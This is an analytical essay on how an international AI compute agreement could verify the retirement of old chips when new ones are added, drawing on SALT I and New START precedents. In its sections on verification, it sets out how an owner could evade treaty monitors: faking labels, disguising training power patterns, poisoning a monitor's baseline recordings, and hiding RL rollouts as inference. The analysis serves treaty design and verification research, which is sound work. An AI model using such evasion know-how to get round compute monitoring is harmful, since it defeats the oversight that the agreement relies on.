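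One way to lengthen that time is to store the chips in a third country, which would have to agree before anyone took them back. Another is to adapt a device for monitoring working chips, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The device puts a secure processor alongside the AI chip, possibly in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If such enclosures worked on stored chips, a government that broke into its own warehouse would find the chips destroyed.

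Power-off has an even shorter reactivation time. The MIRI draft uses it when inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing: the owner has to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices keep confirming that they stay off. This suits a temporary dispute. As a form of retirement it would require monitoring for as long as the agreement lasted, and Country A would have to find another building for its new chips. (Chips that keep running under a restriction are a separate case, since they have not retired at all.)

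Disabling chips electronically might be cheaper than shredding them. A manufacturer could include tiny fuses that, when blown on command, permanently stop a chip from starting. As far as is publicly known, Nvidia did not design the A100 or H100 for this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state, although weaker versions could be ready in months.

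Inspectors would also have trouble confirming that a chip had been disabled. A chip with blown fuses and a working chip whose owner has changed its software to ignore commands may look the same from outside. The SS-23 vehicles are a warning, because their owner had kept everything it needed to reverse the work. Electronic disabling makes more sense as an extra step before shredding, so that a chip stolen on the way to the shredder is worth less.

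Selling a chip abroad does not retire it. If Country A sold all 866,000 chips to a country outside the agreement, total working compute would rise by the full 455,000 H100-equivalents of its new B200s. Country A could then rent the old chips back over the internet and use 1,644,000 H100-equivalents, up from 1,189,000 before the exchange.

A sale between parties can work if the chips move from one country's count to the other's. The buyer would then have to retire equivalent capacity or use part of a free allowance. The MIRI draft's transfer procedure would help, since it would require parties to give at least 14 days' notice of any transfer, wait for approval, and let inspectors observe it. The seller would recover most of the chips' value, which makes a sale the best alternative to destruction for hardware that still works well.

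### Matching serial numbers and watching the shredder

The main risk with destruction is that the chip in the shredder is not the one on the list. An owner could move the label from a working H100 to a dead one, shred the dead one, and keep a working chip that no longer exists on paper. A procedure modelled on START I's rules for mobile missiles could make this difficult:

1. The owner gives 30 days' notice and lists the model, serial number and location of every chip it wants to retire.
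2. Inspectors check the list against the declared inventory. The register in the MIRI draft would include serial numbers where available.
3. Inspectors choose a random sample from the list and run a short test on each chip to confirm that it works and is the right model.
4. They seal the servers until destruction, then read each chip's number just before it goes into the shredder.
5. The agreement's technical body issues a certificate and removes the numbers from the inventory. Only then does the owner get credit.

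The random sample can be small. If a share *f* of the chips are fakes, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is:

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n*

Suppose 1 per cent of Country A's batch, or 8,660 chips, are dead ones with false labels. Inspectors who tested a sample of 300 would find at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. If only 0.1 per cent are fakes, they would need to test about 3,000 for the same chance. This assumes that the owner cannot predict which chips the inspectors will choose.

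Inspectors can also check a chip's identity electronically. Some chips hold a secret number, called a private key, that can be used to prove their identity without revealing the key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted this key could fake a chip's location. A stolen key would also let one chip pass for another, so a physical label and an electronic identity together are safer than either alone.

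Dead chips are the weak spot because inspectors cannot query them electronically. If an agreement gives credit for chips that fail after the baseline date, inspectors will have to rely on the manufacturer's markings on the package, which are harder to move than a label on a server. They could also compare the claimed failures with the normal rate for that model, and ask for an explanation from any owner whose failure rate was twice that of other owners.

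The work would be far larger than anything under SALT I. The Soviet Union could retire at most 210 launchers for credit, while Country A's single exchange involves about 108,000 servers. If a team needed 15 minutes to open a server, read eight numbers and feed the chips into a shredder, the job would take about 27,000 team-hours. Fifty teams working eight hours a day could finish in 68 working days, or a little over three months. The 15 minutes is a guess. At an hour per server, the same teams would need more than a year.

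This is a lot of labour, but not unreasonable for an exchange worth billions of dollars. The owner's staff could do most of the dismantling, while inspectors would mainly have to watch and record. Nearly 70 per cent of the chips would be A100s, which provide only about 40 per cent of the credit, so Country A could save time by handing in more H100s instead. If it handed in only H100s, it would need 455,000 of them, and the number of servers would fall by almost half.

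### What happens to the empty data hall

Shredding old chips leaves the data hall with its grid connection, transformers and cooling, all of which are useful for newer chips.

This was less of a problem for SALT I because the replacement launchers were on submarines. A new submarine had no use for an old missile site, so the Commission could let each side reuse whatever remained there, provided that nobody used it to store, support or launch ICBMs. If a chip agreement copied this rule, Country A could fill its old halls with ordinary servers but not with B200s. It would have to build new halls for the B200s while the old ones stood half-used, and a company short of electricity would probably refuse to do that.

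Leaving the site alone is risky too. The B200s need less than half the power of the chips they replace, so Country A's halls would have 226 megawatts to spare, not counting cooling. That is enough for another 226,000 B200s, equivalent to about 514,000 H100s, which is more compute than the original exchange involved. If the country broke the agreement, it could install new chips as fast as it could get them.

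The spare power also makes stored chips more dangerous, because it could run all 266,000 retired H100s and about 100,000 of the A100s, together nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Sealing chips in storage next to a hall with spare power is therefore much closer to switching them off than to destroying them.

The arms control negotiators sometimes extended retirement to buildings. The United States had started work on a missile defence site at Malmstrom, Montana, which the ABM Treaty did not allow it to finish. A companion document, *Procedures Governing Dismantling or Destruction, and Notification Thereof, for ABM Systems* (1974), required crews to cut off the steel reinforcing rods on the radar buildings. Buildings with partly finished walls had to stay uncovered for six months. START I similarly required crews to remove fixed structures that housed mobile missile launchers and to dig up or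 blow up their foundations.

For chips, the best compromise is probably to limit the site's power. Country A could keep the 200 megawatts that its new chips need, plus a margin for cooling, and give up the equipment that delivers the rest. It could sell that equipment or let the utility move it to a site with no AI chips. Large transformers have recently taken two years or more to replace, much longer than a chip takes to make, so giving them up would delay reactivation more than a few extra months of chip production would.

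It would also restore some of the visibility that the 1974 procedures relied on. Transformers and much of the cooling equipment usually stand outdoors. An agreement could require the owner to leave the empty foundations uncovered for six months, as Soviet crews had to leave their silos open, so that satellites could check for replacements. Analysts would also have to look for gas turbines, since some data centre owners generate their own power and can bring in smaller units by truck.

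A power limit would need regular revision. If the next generation of chips did twice as much computing per watt, Country A could replace the 200,000 B200s at an equal computing rate and use half the power. Unless the limit fell with each exchange, every round of retirement would free another 100 megawatts or so for chips the agreement did not allow.

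## Chips that stay in service but change their use

Shredding a working chip wastes the computing it could still do, so owners might ask for credit for old chips that they keep running but use only for inference. Country A could then relabel its 266,000 H100s as inference chips, keep them all, and still switch on its new B200s.

The relabelled chips could still train a model just as well. On the assumptions used earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, which is 11 per cent of the 266,000 relabelled chips. All of them together could in principle finish the run in 11 days. Engineers can switch the chips from one use to the other by loading different software, which takes hours or days and changes nothing outside the building. The 1974 procedures for launchers required reactivation to take about as long as new construction.

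### How far training and inference overlap

Training on a piece of text has three steps. The chips run the text through the model (the forward pass), work out how each parameter should change (the backward pass), and then change the parameters (the optimiser update). Inference uses only forward passes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as many operations as running the model on it.

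An H100 can do all three steps because they use the same kind of arithmetic. The steps differ mainly in memory and communication. With common methods, training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter and inference about two. A 100-billion-parameter model fits on three H100s for inference but needs at least 20 for training. A large training run also links thousands of chips so they can combine their updates. A cluster built for training can therefore run inference at any time, but one built for inference may need faster links before it can train a large model.

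Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because much of it consists of running the model. The model attempts a batch of problems, usually making several attempts, called rollouts, at each. A program or another model scores the rollouts, and the chips then update the model's parameters. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which rollouts took about 70 per cent, 85 per cent and over 90 per cent of training time. Their own smaller test gave 49 per cent, or 58 per cent when the model wrote out longer reasoning. Developers generate rollouts with the same software they use to serve customers.

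Rollouts take up a larger share of a reinforcement learning run's time than of its operations because a chip that is generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, as *SortedRL* (2026) explains. If the model trains once on everything it generates, rollouts account for only about a quarter of the FLOP. An owner could run the rollouts on chips with an inference-only label and the updates on unrestricted ones. If rollouts took 70 per cent of the chip time, a run that needed 30,000 H100s could use 21,000 restricted chips without any of them performing a backward pass.

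The text that leaves such a site can also be valuable for training. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats a model's rollouts as a second record of what it has learned, alongside its parameters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that rules may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference.

Developers mostly keep secret how they divide their computing between training and inference. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for 2025 or 2026. Dean and Larsen's budget is broadly similar, but it is only illustrative.

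Any such split depends on whether rollouts count as training or inference. Suppose a company uses 70 per cent of its chip time for research and training. Half of that time goes to reinforcement learning, and rollouts take up 70 per cent of the reinforcement learning time. About a quarter of the company's chip time would then serve training but look like inference. The company could report a training share of 70 per cent or 45 per cent, and defend either figure.

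### How arms control handled changes of use

SALT I dealt with two changes of this kind. The first was converting silos for light or older missiles into silos for heavy ones, which Article II banned. A converted silo would still have counted as one launcher, so a limit on the number of launchers could not have prevented conversion by itself. The ban was enforceable because heavy missiles needed larger silos, and satellites could photograph the digging.

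The negotiators still found it hard to define how much a silo could be enlarged. In the State Department record of 25 May 1972, Smirnov resisted the limit of 10 to 15 per cent and asked what the two sides would do about a silo enlarged by 15½ per cent. The Soviet Union later got around the limit with the SS-19, but converting silos to hold SS-9s would still have been slow and visible.

The second change was refitting old submarines with modern missiles. The Protocol to the *Interim Agreement* counted these missiles on any submarine, "regardless of type". When the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked whether the G-class boats could really be refitted this way, Kissinger replied, "I don't think it's worthwhile, but it's technically possible." The clause meant that the Americans did not have to guess whether Moscow planned to do it.

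SALT I also made an exception for launchers at test ranges, which either side could build or convert if it used them only for testing and training. The two sides also agreed not to increase the number of test and training launchers significantly, so neither had to rely only on the other's stated purpose.

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, went further by giving full credit for a change of use. It limited each country to a total of 800 missile launchers and nuclear-capable bombers, and a country could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so that it could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. The United States disabled 56 missile tubes, four on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines, and converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. In February 2018, when the limits took effect, it declared exactly 800.

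Russia's Foreign Ministry responded that it could not confirm the tubes and bombers were no longer usable for nuclear weapons. Russian officials argued that the United States could reverse the conversions. They also objected that it had reclassified four silos as training launchers, which brought the disputed total to 101. The United States maintained that its conversions met the treaty's terms.

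New START let Russia inspect converted equipment and had a joint commission to settle disputes. The two governments had still not resolved their dispute over converted American launch tubes and bombers when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later. American crews had at least physically altered that equipment, whereas an H100 relabelled for another use would be identical to one that trains models.

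### Chips built or locked for inference

One remedy is a chip that lacks something training needs. Google's first AI chip, in use from 2015, worked mainly with 8-bit whole numbers, which were precise enough to run a trained model but too coarse to train one in the usual way. Developers have since learned to do much of their training with 8-bit numbers in a different format, so low precision is no longer a dependable barrier. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the tools that governments would need to start developing early.

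Inspectors would only have to confirm such a chip's design, so they would learn almost nothing about its owner's work. But the chip would not affect the H100s already in use, and it could still generate rollouts.

It might be possible to add a lock to an ordinary chip instead, using a secure processor like the one that could guard chips in storage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which the processor keeps records of the computation and blocks any operation that would take a training run above an agreed limit. The processor also has to recognise when an owner resumes a run on other chips or combines the results of several runs. Otherwise the owner could split one large run into many small ones.

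This would suit an offset rule well, because the chip could serve customers at full speed and keep its model and data private, but the technology is still at the design stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that security features inside chips raise severe trust problems, since one side's suppliers may have built them. China would have reason to worry that an American lock could also switch off its chips or leak their data.

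*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes hardware that slows AI work only when necessary, as an alternative to shutting a chip down. This might be useful in an emergency, but it wouldn't work as a permanent inference-only lock unless it could slow training without slowing inference.

### Limits on the links between chips

Another remedy is to limit communication between groups of chips, which makes large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can still carry text questions and answers, which need little capacity, but the updates that chips exchange in training need far more.

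Suppose each group can send and receive 10 megabytes a second. If its chips write 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, the text itself takes less than 1 megabyte. One full update for a model with 100 billion parameters is about 200 gigabytes:

*200 gigabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per second = 20,000 seconds, or about 5½ hours*

An ordinary training run makes an update every few seconds, so these groups could not work together in the usual way. A single group of 128 H100s could still train by itself. In 100 days it could perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under half the limit that Scher and colleagues propose in their draft treaty. Completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 230 groups.

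The limit would also hinder reinforcement learning, because the owner would have to send each new version of the model to the chips that produce the rollouts. The limit would suit a text service best, since video takes far more capacity.

Better training methods could undermine this remedy. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which chips exchanged much less data than before and still produced comparable models. If developers compressed each update to a quarter of its size, sending it would take less than an hour and a half. The groups could train separately for that long, combine their results, and continue. This would probably be less efficient than normal training but might be good enough for a government that wanted to cheat.

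Small changes to a model would be even easier to send. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training, updates only a small fraction of the parameters. An update covering 0.1 per cent of them would be about 200 megabytes and take 20 seconds to send. A limit tight enough to stop such updates would also start to interfere with serving customers.

Even so, this may be one of the quicker remedies to introduce. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring. Inspectors would learn the cluster's layout and how much data passes through it, but would not see any code. Five of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some restriction on bandwidth or delay. Making sure that nobody adds a cable after the inspectors leave would be harder.

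### Workload records and sample re-running

Inspectors could also let the owner use the chips freely but require it to record every job. They would choose a sample of the jobs to rerun on separate machines and compare the results. If the verified jobs accounted for almost all of the chip-hours, too few would remain for a secret training run.

This would require nearly complete records. The relabelled H100s provide about 2.3 billion chip-hours a year, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million. To rule out one such run, the records would have to account for more than 97 per cent of the year's chip-hours, or more than 99.7 per cent to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP.

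Inspectors also need to know that the owner has not changed the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device placed on the connections between a data centre and the outside world. The device converts all the traffic into hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data, and sends only those to the inspectors. The owner keeps the original data in case the inspectors ask for a sample. The sample can be small, as with chips sent for shredding. About 3,200 random checks would very probably expose an owner who had falsified 0.1 per cent of the records.

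Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it much harder to get the results of secret training out of the building, but it would not directly prevent the training itself. Someone would also have to guard the building, since an employee could otherwise carry a model out on a disk.

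When an auditor re-runs a job on a different type of chip, the same model can give different answers to the same question, because different chips round numbers differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that an auditor therefore cannot treat every mismatch as evidence of cheating. An owner might hide other work by blaming mismatches on rounding.

Recent results suggest that this problem can largely be solved for inference. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has the original run and the check use the same random numbers to choose each token, which leaves little room for innocent differences between the two. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that software imitating every rounding step exactly predicted the outputs of four types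 of Nvidia chip, including the A100 and H100.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. To re-run a job, someone needs the model and the customer's request, which could contain medical records or military plans. The usual proposal is a separate cluster that both sides trust not to leak anything. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list it as an unsolved infrastructure problem. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include re-running.

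### Sensors and inspectors on site

Measuring the chips as they work would reveal less. Training repeats a cycle of calculation, communication and updates, and the chips' power use changes as they move through it. In 2026 researchers tested whether they could recognise this pattern even when an owner tried to disguise it.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, and tested nine chip models. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other types of work.

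In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe but compared the chip's current with recordings of permitted work. This method needs no examples of cheating, because it flags anything that doesn't match the recordings. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole facility.

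| Test | Position of the sensor | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | inside the chip | 98.2% of work classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | on the chip's power cable | 97% of work classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | on the chip's power cable | 100% of training flagged | at least 99.9% flagged |
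| Kimpson and colleagues | at the facility's power supply (simulated) | at least 96% of training runs detected | 87% detected within a day |

These are good results for such a new field. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried for disguising training reduced its speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The disguise that worked best against the facility meter varied the amount of work in each training step. In a small test, training with this disguise took 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

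Country A would still have enough chips to use this disguise. With 93 per cent more computing, its 10^26 run would need about 56,000 H100s for 100 days, only 21 per cent of the relabelled chips. In about one in eight of the simulated runs with this disguise, the meter's test would probably never have raised an alarm, however long the monitoring continued.

The number of chips could also overwhelm the inspectors. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 266,000 separate monitors would raise about 30,000 false alarms an hour. One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, and the test used a very small model on one chip. Inspectors could look for alarms on many chips at once, but a system for a real data centre would have to raise far fewer false alarms.

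An owner might also interfere with the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson found that mixing 90 seconds of training into about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm threshold could completely hide one form of disguised training. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

A sensor built into the chip reports its readings through software the owner controls, so the owner could fake them unless the hardware prevented it. An external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it. A facility power meter is much easier to install, but permitted fine-tuning can set off a false alarm, and batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out the pattern of power use.

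A meter is also not much use for measuring the amount of hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers as the facility study, uses power draw to derive an upper limit on hidden computing. In the facility study, they call that limit weak against an owner who is trying to cheat.

These sensors work without access to a model or its data. But Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used similar physical signals to recover the design and parameters of neural networks. A company might therefore accept a slow meter on the building but object to a fast probe on every chip.

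Even a perfect sensor could not identify all reinforcement learning as training. If a site only generates rollouts, the sensor will correctly report inference, although the work is part of a training run. To detect this, inspectors would have to look at what the model was writing and where the text went. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a system that would scan all prompts, tool use and outputs for prohibited research. A similar scan might find rollouts, but it would be the most intrusive measure discussed here, and few companies or armed forces would welcome it.

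Human inspectors are the most readily available option. Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include them, and Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. Inspectors could spot new cables and guard the sensors, but they couldn't tell what a chip was doing by looking at it. They would also see the building's layout and security.

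*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines some simpler checks on the use of exported American chips, which governments could introduce in about a year. For agreements between rival states, Baker and colleagues expect chip owners to be able to get around the technical methods until there is much more research and testing.

### Counting every chip or giving partial credit

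An offset rule could avoid most of these problems by counting every chip capable of training, whatever its owner uses it for, which is the logic of "regardless of type". Inspectors would need to know that a chip exists and what model it is, but not what it is doing, so customers' data and military work would stay private.

The alternative is to give an owner some credit for each chip it verifiably restricts to inference. Suppose Country A destroys all its A100s and either keeps its 266,000 H100s unrestricted or restricts them to inference.

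| Rule | B200s Country A can add | Training capacity if the lock holds (H100-equivalents) | Training capacity if the lock fails (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every capable chip counts in full | 83,000 | 1,189,000 (no lock) | 1,189,000 (no lock) |
| Half credit for a locked chip | 142,000 | 1,056,000 | 1,322,000 |
| Full credit for a locked chip | 200,000 | 1,189,000 | 1,455,000 |

With half credit, Country A's training capacity falls by 11 per cent if the lock works and rises by 11 per cent if it fails. With full credit, its capacity stays the same if the lock works and rises by 22 per cent if it fails. Full credit is therefore a bad deal for the other side unless the lock is almost certain to hold.

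For average training capacity to stay at or below the baseline, the credit must follow a simple rule:

*credit per locked chip ≤ probability that the lock holds*

If the parties think a lock has a 60 per cent chance of holding against a determined government, each locked H100 should earn no more than 0.6 H100-equivalents of credit. A cautious government would offer less, because a flaw in the lock would probably unlock all 266,000 chips at once, perhaps during a crisis.

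Partial credit gives owners a reason to install locks and lets useful chips keep serving customers. A full count would force a country that mainly wanted more inference to give up as much old capacity as one that wanted to train larger models.

But an H100 locked to inference adds almost as much to the danger as an unlocked one if the parties are worried about the number of AI agents at work or about AI systems that speed up research. Even at half credit, Country A could increase its total inference capacity by 11 per cent. Partial credit makes sense only if the parties are mainly worried about large training runs and the lock also deals with rollouts.

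With the technology of late 2026, counting repurposed chips in full is the safer rule. The parties could add partial credit later if a lock survived serious attempts to break it. Before any owner receives credit, they should agree on the exact lock and let each side's engineers attack it. Under New START, the United States removed its converted tubes and bombers from the count while Russia was still disputing whether the conversions were good enough.

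## Setting deadlines and responding when a party is late

An offset rule has to set a date by which a party must retire its old capacity. If a party may switch on new chips before retiring the old ones, it can use both in the meantime. SALT I allowed a similar overlap between old and new launchers for up to four months, and in 1976 the Soviet Union missed that deadline.

### The four-month rule

Under the 1974 procedures, work on the old launchers had to begin no later than the day the replacement submarine started sea trials, and crews had to finish within four months. Graybeal told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the period began when the submarine left port, not when it moved within the harbour.

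This was a sensible trigger, because a submarine has to go to sea before a navy can use it. A submarine on its first trials is also not yet on patrol, so for at least part of the four months the old launchers overlapped with new ones still being tested.

Each side reported its progress on the first day of every session of the Standing Consultative Commission. American intelligence agencies estimated beforehand what the Soviet report should contain. In 1975 they expected the Soviet Union to report 6 submarine launchers above the baseline of 740, but it reported 23. The agencies had noted one more submarine that might have started its trials, and after checking they accepted the Soviet figure. The higher figure meant the Soviet Union had to dismantle more old launchers than the United States had expected, and it had already started dismantling 34 to meet that requirement.

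Although a submarine leaving port is a visible trigger, the Americans relied partly on the Soviets to tell them when it had happened. In October 1976 the CIA estimated the date of one submarine's trials from the time since its launch and from the Soviet report. It assumed that another had sailed because a satellite had photographed it in the last stages of fitting out.

### A commission that met in private

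The two governments set up the Commission in December 1972. Each appointed a commissioner and a deputy, who brought whatever advisers they needed. *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), an official American paper, lists eight sessions in Geneva between May 1973 and May 1976, each lasting about two to eleven weeks. The Commission had to meet at least twice a year, and either side could call an extra session, as the United States did in January 1975. Between sessions, the commissioners could write to each other.

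The American commissioner could not raise a complaint on his own. *SALT Compliance* (Connor, 1976), a White House memorandum, forwarded a Pentagon paper that describes the steps. Intelligence analysts first reported what they had seen. A working group from several departments then judged whether it raised a question of compliance, and a more senior panel took up the important or disputed cases. In every case the President decided whether to raise the matter with Moscow.

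The Commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal as commissioner, told senators that privacy made the exchanges more candid. Graybeal added that the two sides could clear up an ambiguous sighting before outsiders concluded that one of them had broken the agreement. He also thought the Commission had discussed sensitive cases without revealing how American intelligence had learned of them.

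Because the Commission's proceedings were private, the American public could not see whether the government was pressing its complaints. By January 1976, accusations of Soviet cheating were common enough that the Pentagon drafted an unclassified account of the disputes for Congress. President Gerald Ford wrote on the draft that it "may answer responsible critics." The Soviet Union complained in the Commission about breaches of privacy.

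A commission for chips would need similar confidentiality, since its members would discuss company secrets as well as intelligence. But it should probably publish how each case ended. Graybeal, who favoured privacy while a case was open, told senators that the question of publishing results should be reconsidered.

### Fifty-one launchers due, eight finished

By early 1976 the Soviet Union had sent enough new submarines to sea that it had to dismantle 51 old launchers by about 1 March. The CIA found that crews had finished dismantling eight.

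The United States decided to complain, but the Soviet side raised the matter first. In early April, at the Commission's spring session, it admitted that 41 launchers were late. Graybeal said it gave technical reasons for the delay. It promised to finish the work by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers start sea trials until the work was done.

On 1 June Moscow announced that it had dismantled all 51 launchers under the agreed procedures. The State Department's 1979 account, which the Senate committee printed with its hearing, says of the two promises that "both conditions were met." The CIA's figures from October 1976 suggest that this assessment was too favorable to Moscow.

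| Date in 1976 | Launchers due for completion | What Moscow reported | What the CIA found |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 March | 51 | 41 late (admitted in April) | 8 complete |
| 1 June | 51 | 51 complete | no figure |
| 28 September | 51 | 61 complete | no figure |
| Early October | 67 | no figure | at least 39 complete, 20 more essentially complete |

Four months after Moscow said it had finished dismantling 51 launchers, the CIA could confirm only 39. The State Department's conclusion is correct only if the 20 launchers whose dismantling was essentially complete also count.

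A submarine with 16 launchers began its trials in early June, within days of the Soviet announcement. The second promise allowed this only if the Soviets had finished dismantling the 51 launchers. On a strict reading they had not, so the submarine left too early.

### Substance, procedure and the critics

American officials defended their verdict by distinguishing the agreement from the procedures for carrying it out. The agreement limited how many working launchers each country could have. Raymond McCrory, who ran the CIA's SALT support staff, told senators there was no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever exceeded that limit. The Soviet Union had missed the deadline, which appeared only in the procedures.

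Senator Edmund Muskie, not satisfied, asked whether procedures that define what a treaty requires are part of the obligation, so that failing to follow them is at least a technical breach. McCrory said he was not a lawyer, but Graybeal said that Henry Kissinger and Andrei Gromyko had signed the procedures, which bound both countries like any other international agreement. He called the missed deadline a clear violation of the procedures, the only one he knew of.

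Jack Anderson, a newspaper columnist, had gone much further a few days before the hearing. He wrote that the Soviet Union had exceeded 740 submarine launchers by August 1975, and he called its assurance in June 1976 "an out and out lie." In the first charge he misunderstood the offset rule, since Moscow had already started dismantling old launchers in exchange. His second charge was more accurate, because the June announcement was probably false under the procedures as written. But the CIA's figures do not show whether Moscow meant to deceive or thought that a wrecked silo with some equipment lying around it counted as fully dismantled.

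*Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a study by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, focused less on the launchers than on what they suggested about the Soviets. The State Department had mentioned "minor procedural discrepancies" at some sites. To the Heritage Foundation, these suggested that the Soviets would take small advantages wherever they thought American surveillance had relaxed.

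The record only partly supports this argument. A government testing how much it could get away with would probably not have volunteered 23 launchers when the Americans expected 6, or admitted a delay before anyone complained. But Graybeal's assurance that the Soviets met the four-month limit after 1976 seems too generous, at least for that autumn. The CIA's October figures show that work on 8 of the 67 launchers was not even essentially complete.

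Graybeal thought the United States was wasting intelligence resources by checking every detail at sites that were almost completely dismantled. He was probably right that these sites posed little military risk. But an agreement is easy to criticize if all its requirements are binding on paper and the parties then excuse some of them. A rule for chips could avoid this by setting two standards, one for when a chip no longer counts as working capacity and another for when the paperwork and disposal are complete, with a lighter penalty for missing the second.

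### What should start the clock for chips

A cluster has no sea trials, so negotiators would have to choose another event. There are three obvious candidates.

| Trigger | Usual timing | Who could confirm it | How an owner could delay or avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip delivery | weeks or months before use | the manufacturer, and inspectors who read serial numbers | keep the chips in a warehouse elsewhere |
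| Grid connection | often before the chips arrive | the power company; satellites can see the substation | generate power on site, or expand an existing connection |
| First power-on | the start of use | inspectors or meters inside the building | call the first weeks a test, or start a few racks at a time |

Grid connection is the easiest event to see from outside, but it is the least closely tied to computing. A site can have power for months before it has any chips, and an owner that installs B200s in an old data hall may not need a new connection.

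First power-on looks most like sea trials, since it marks the moment when new capacity becomes usable. But a country could install any number of chips, leave them off and stay within its limit. SALT I had a mild form of this problem. The Heritage Foundation complained that the Soviet Union had 64 modern submarines against a limit of 62, and the Carter administration replied that the extra boats did not count because they had not yet had sea trials. A submarine that has not had sea trials still needs months of work, while a finished cluster could be running within hours.

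A deadline that starts at delivery is harder to exploit, as long as delivery anywhere in the country counts, not only delivery to the data centre. It also gives the owner time to prepare. If new chips take one quarter to install, a four-month limit from delivery leaves about a month when old and new chips can run together. If installation takes two quarters, the owner has to retire its old chips about two months before the new ones are ready.

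The safest arrangement uses two of these events. Delivery would start the countdown, and the owner would then have to name the chips it will retire. The owner could not power on the new chips until inspectors confirmed that the named chips had stopped working.

### Why a grace period costs more with chips

Suppose the parties copied SALT I instead and gave Country A 120 days from power-on. It switches on its 200,000 B200s, worth 455,000 H100-equivalents, and keeps all 866,000 old chips running until the last day. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the extra chips would perform:

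*455,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 10.37 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP*

That is enough for nineteen training runs of 10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train. At the current pace, a four-month grace period is also long enough for a company to train several successive models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report on Anthropic's data, notes that the company's charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November.

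If Country A shreds its H100s two months late, it keeps those models and everything else the chips produced, and it can copy the models onto any other chips it owns. When a Soviet crew demolished a silo two months late, by contrast, the extra capability disappeared with the silo.

Delay therefore also adds substantial compute. Each extra day of overlap adds about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a week adds slightly more than one training run of 10^26 FLOP. A delay from 1 March to 1 June, like the one in 1976, would add 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

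Limited power would help keep owners from running all their old and new chips together during a grace period. Country A would need 626 megawatts, plus cooling, to run both. An owner short of power would have to switch off some old chips anyway, so the owners with the most spare power would gain the most from a grace period.

### Retiring first, or in stages

The opposite rule would make Country A retire its old chips before it switched on any new ones. At the pace calculated earlier for fifty teams of inspectors, shredding the old chips would take about 95 days. Country A's capacity would steadily fall by 38 per cent over that time, and it would lose about 7 × 10^26 FLOP of computing. Companies would have to turn away customers while finished B200s sat unused.

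Splitting the exchange into ten batches would remove most of that loss. Country A would shred about 87,000 old chips, receive a certificate, switch on 20,000 B200s and start on the next batch. Its capacity would never fall more than 4 per cent below the starting level.

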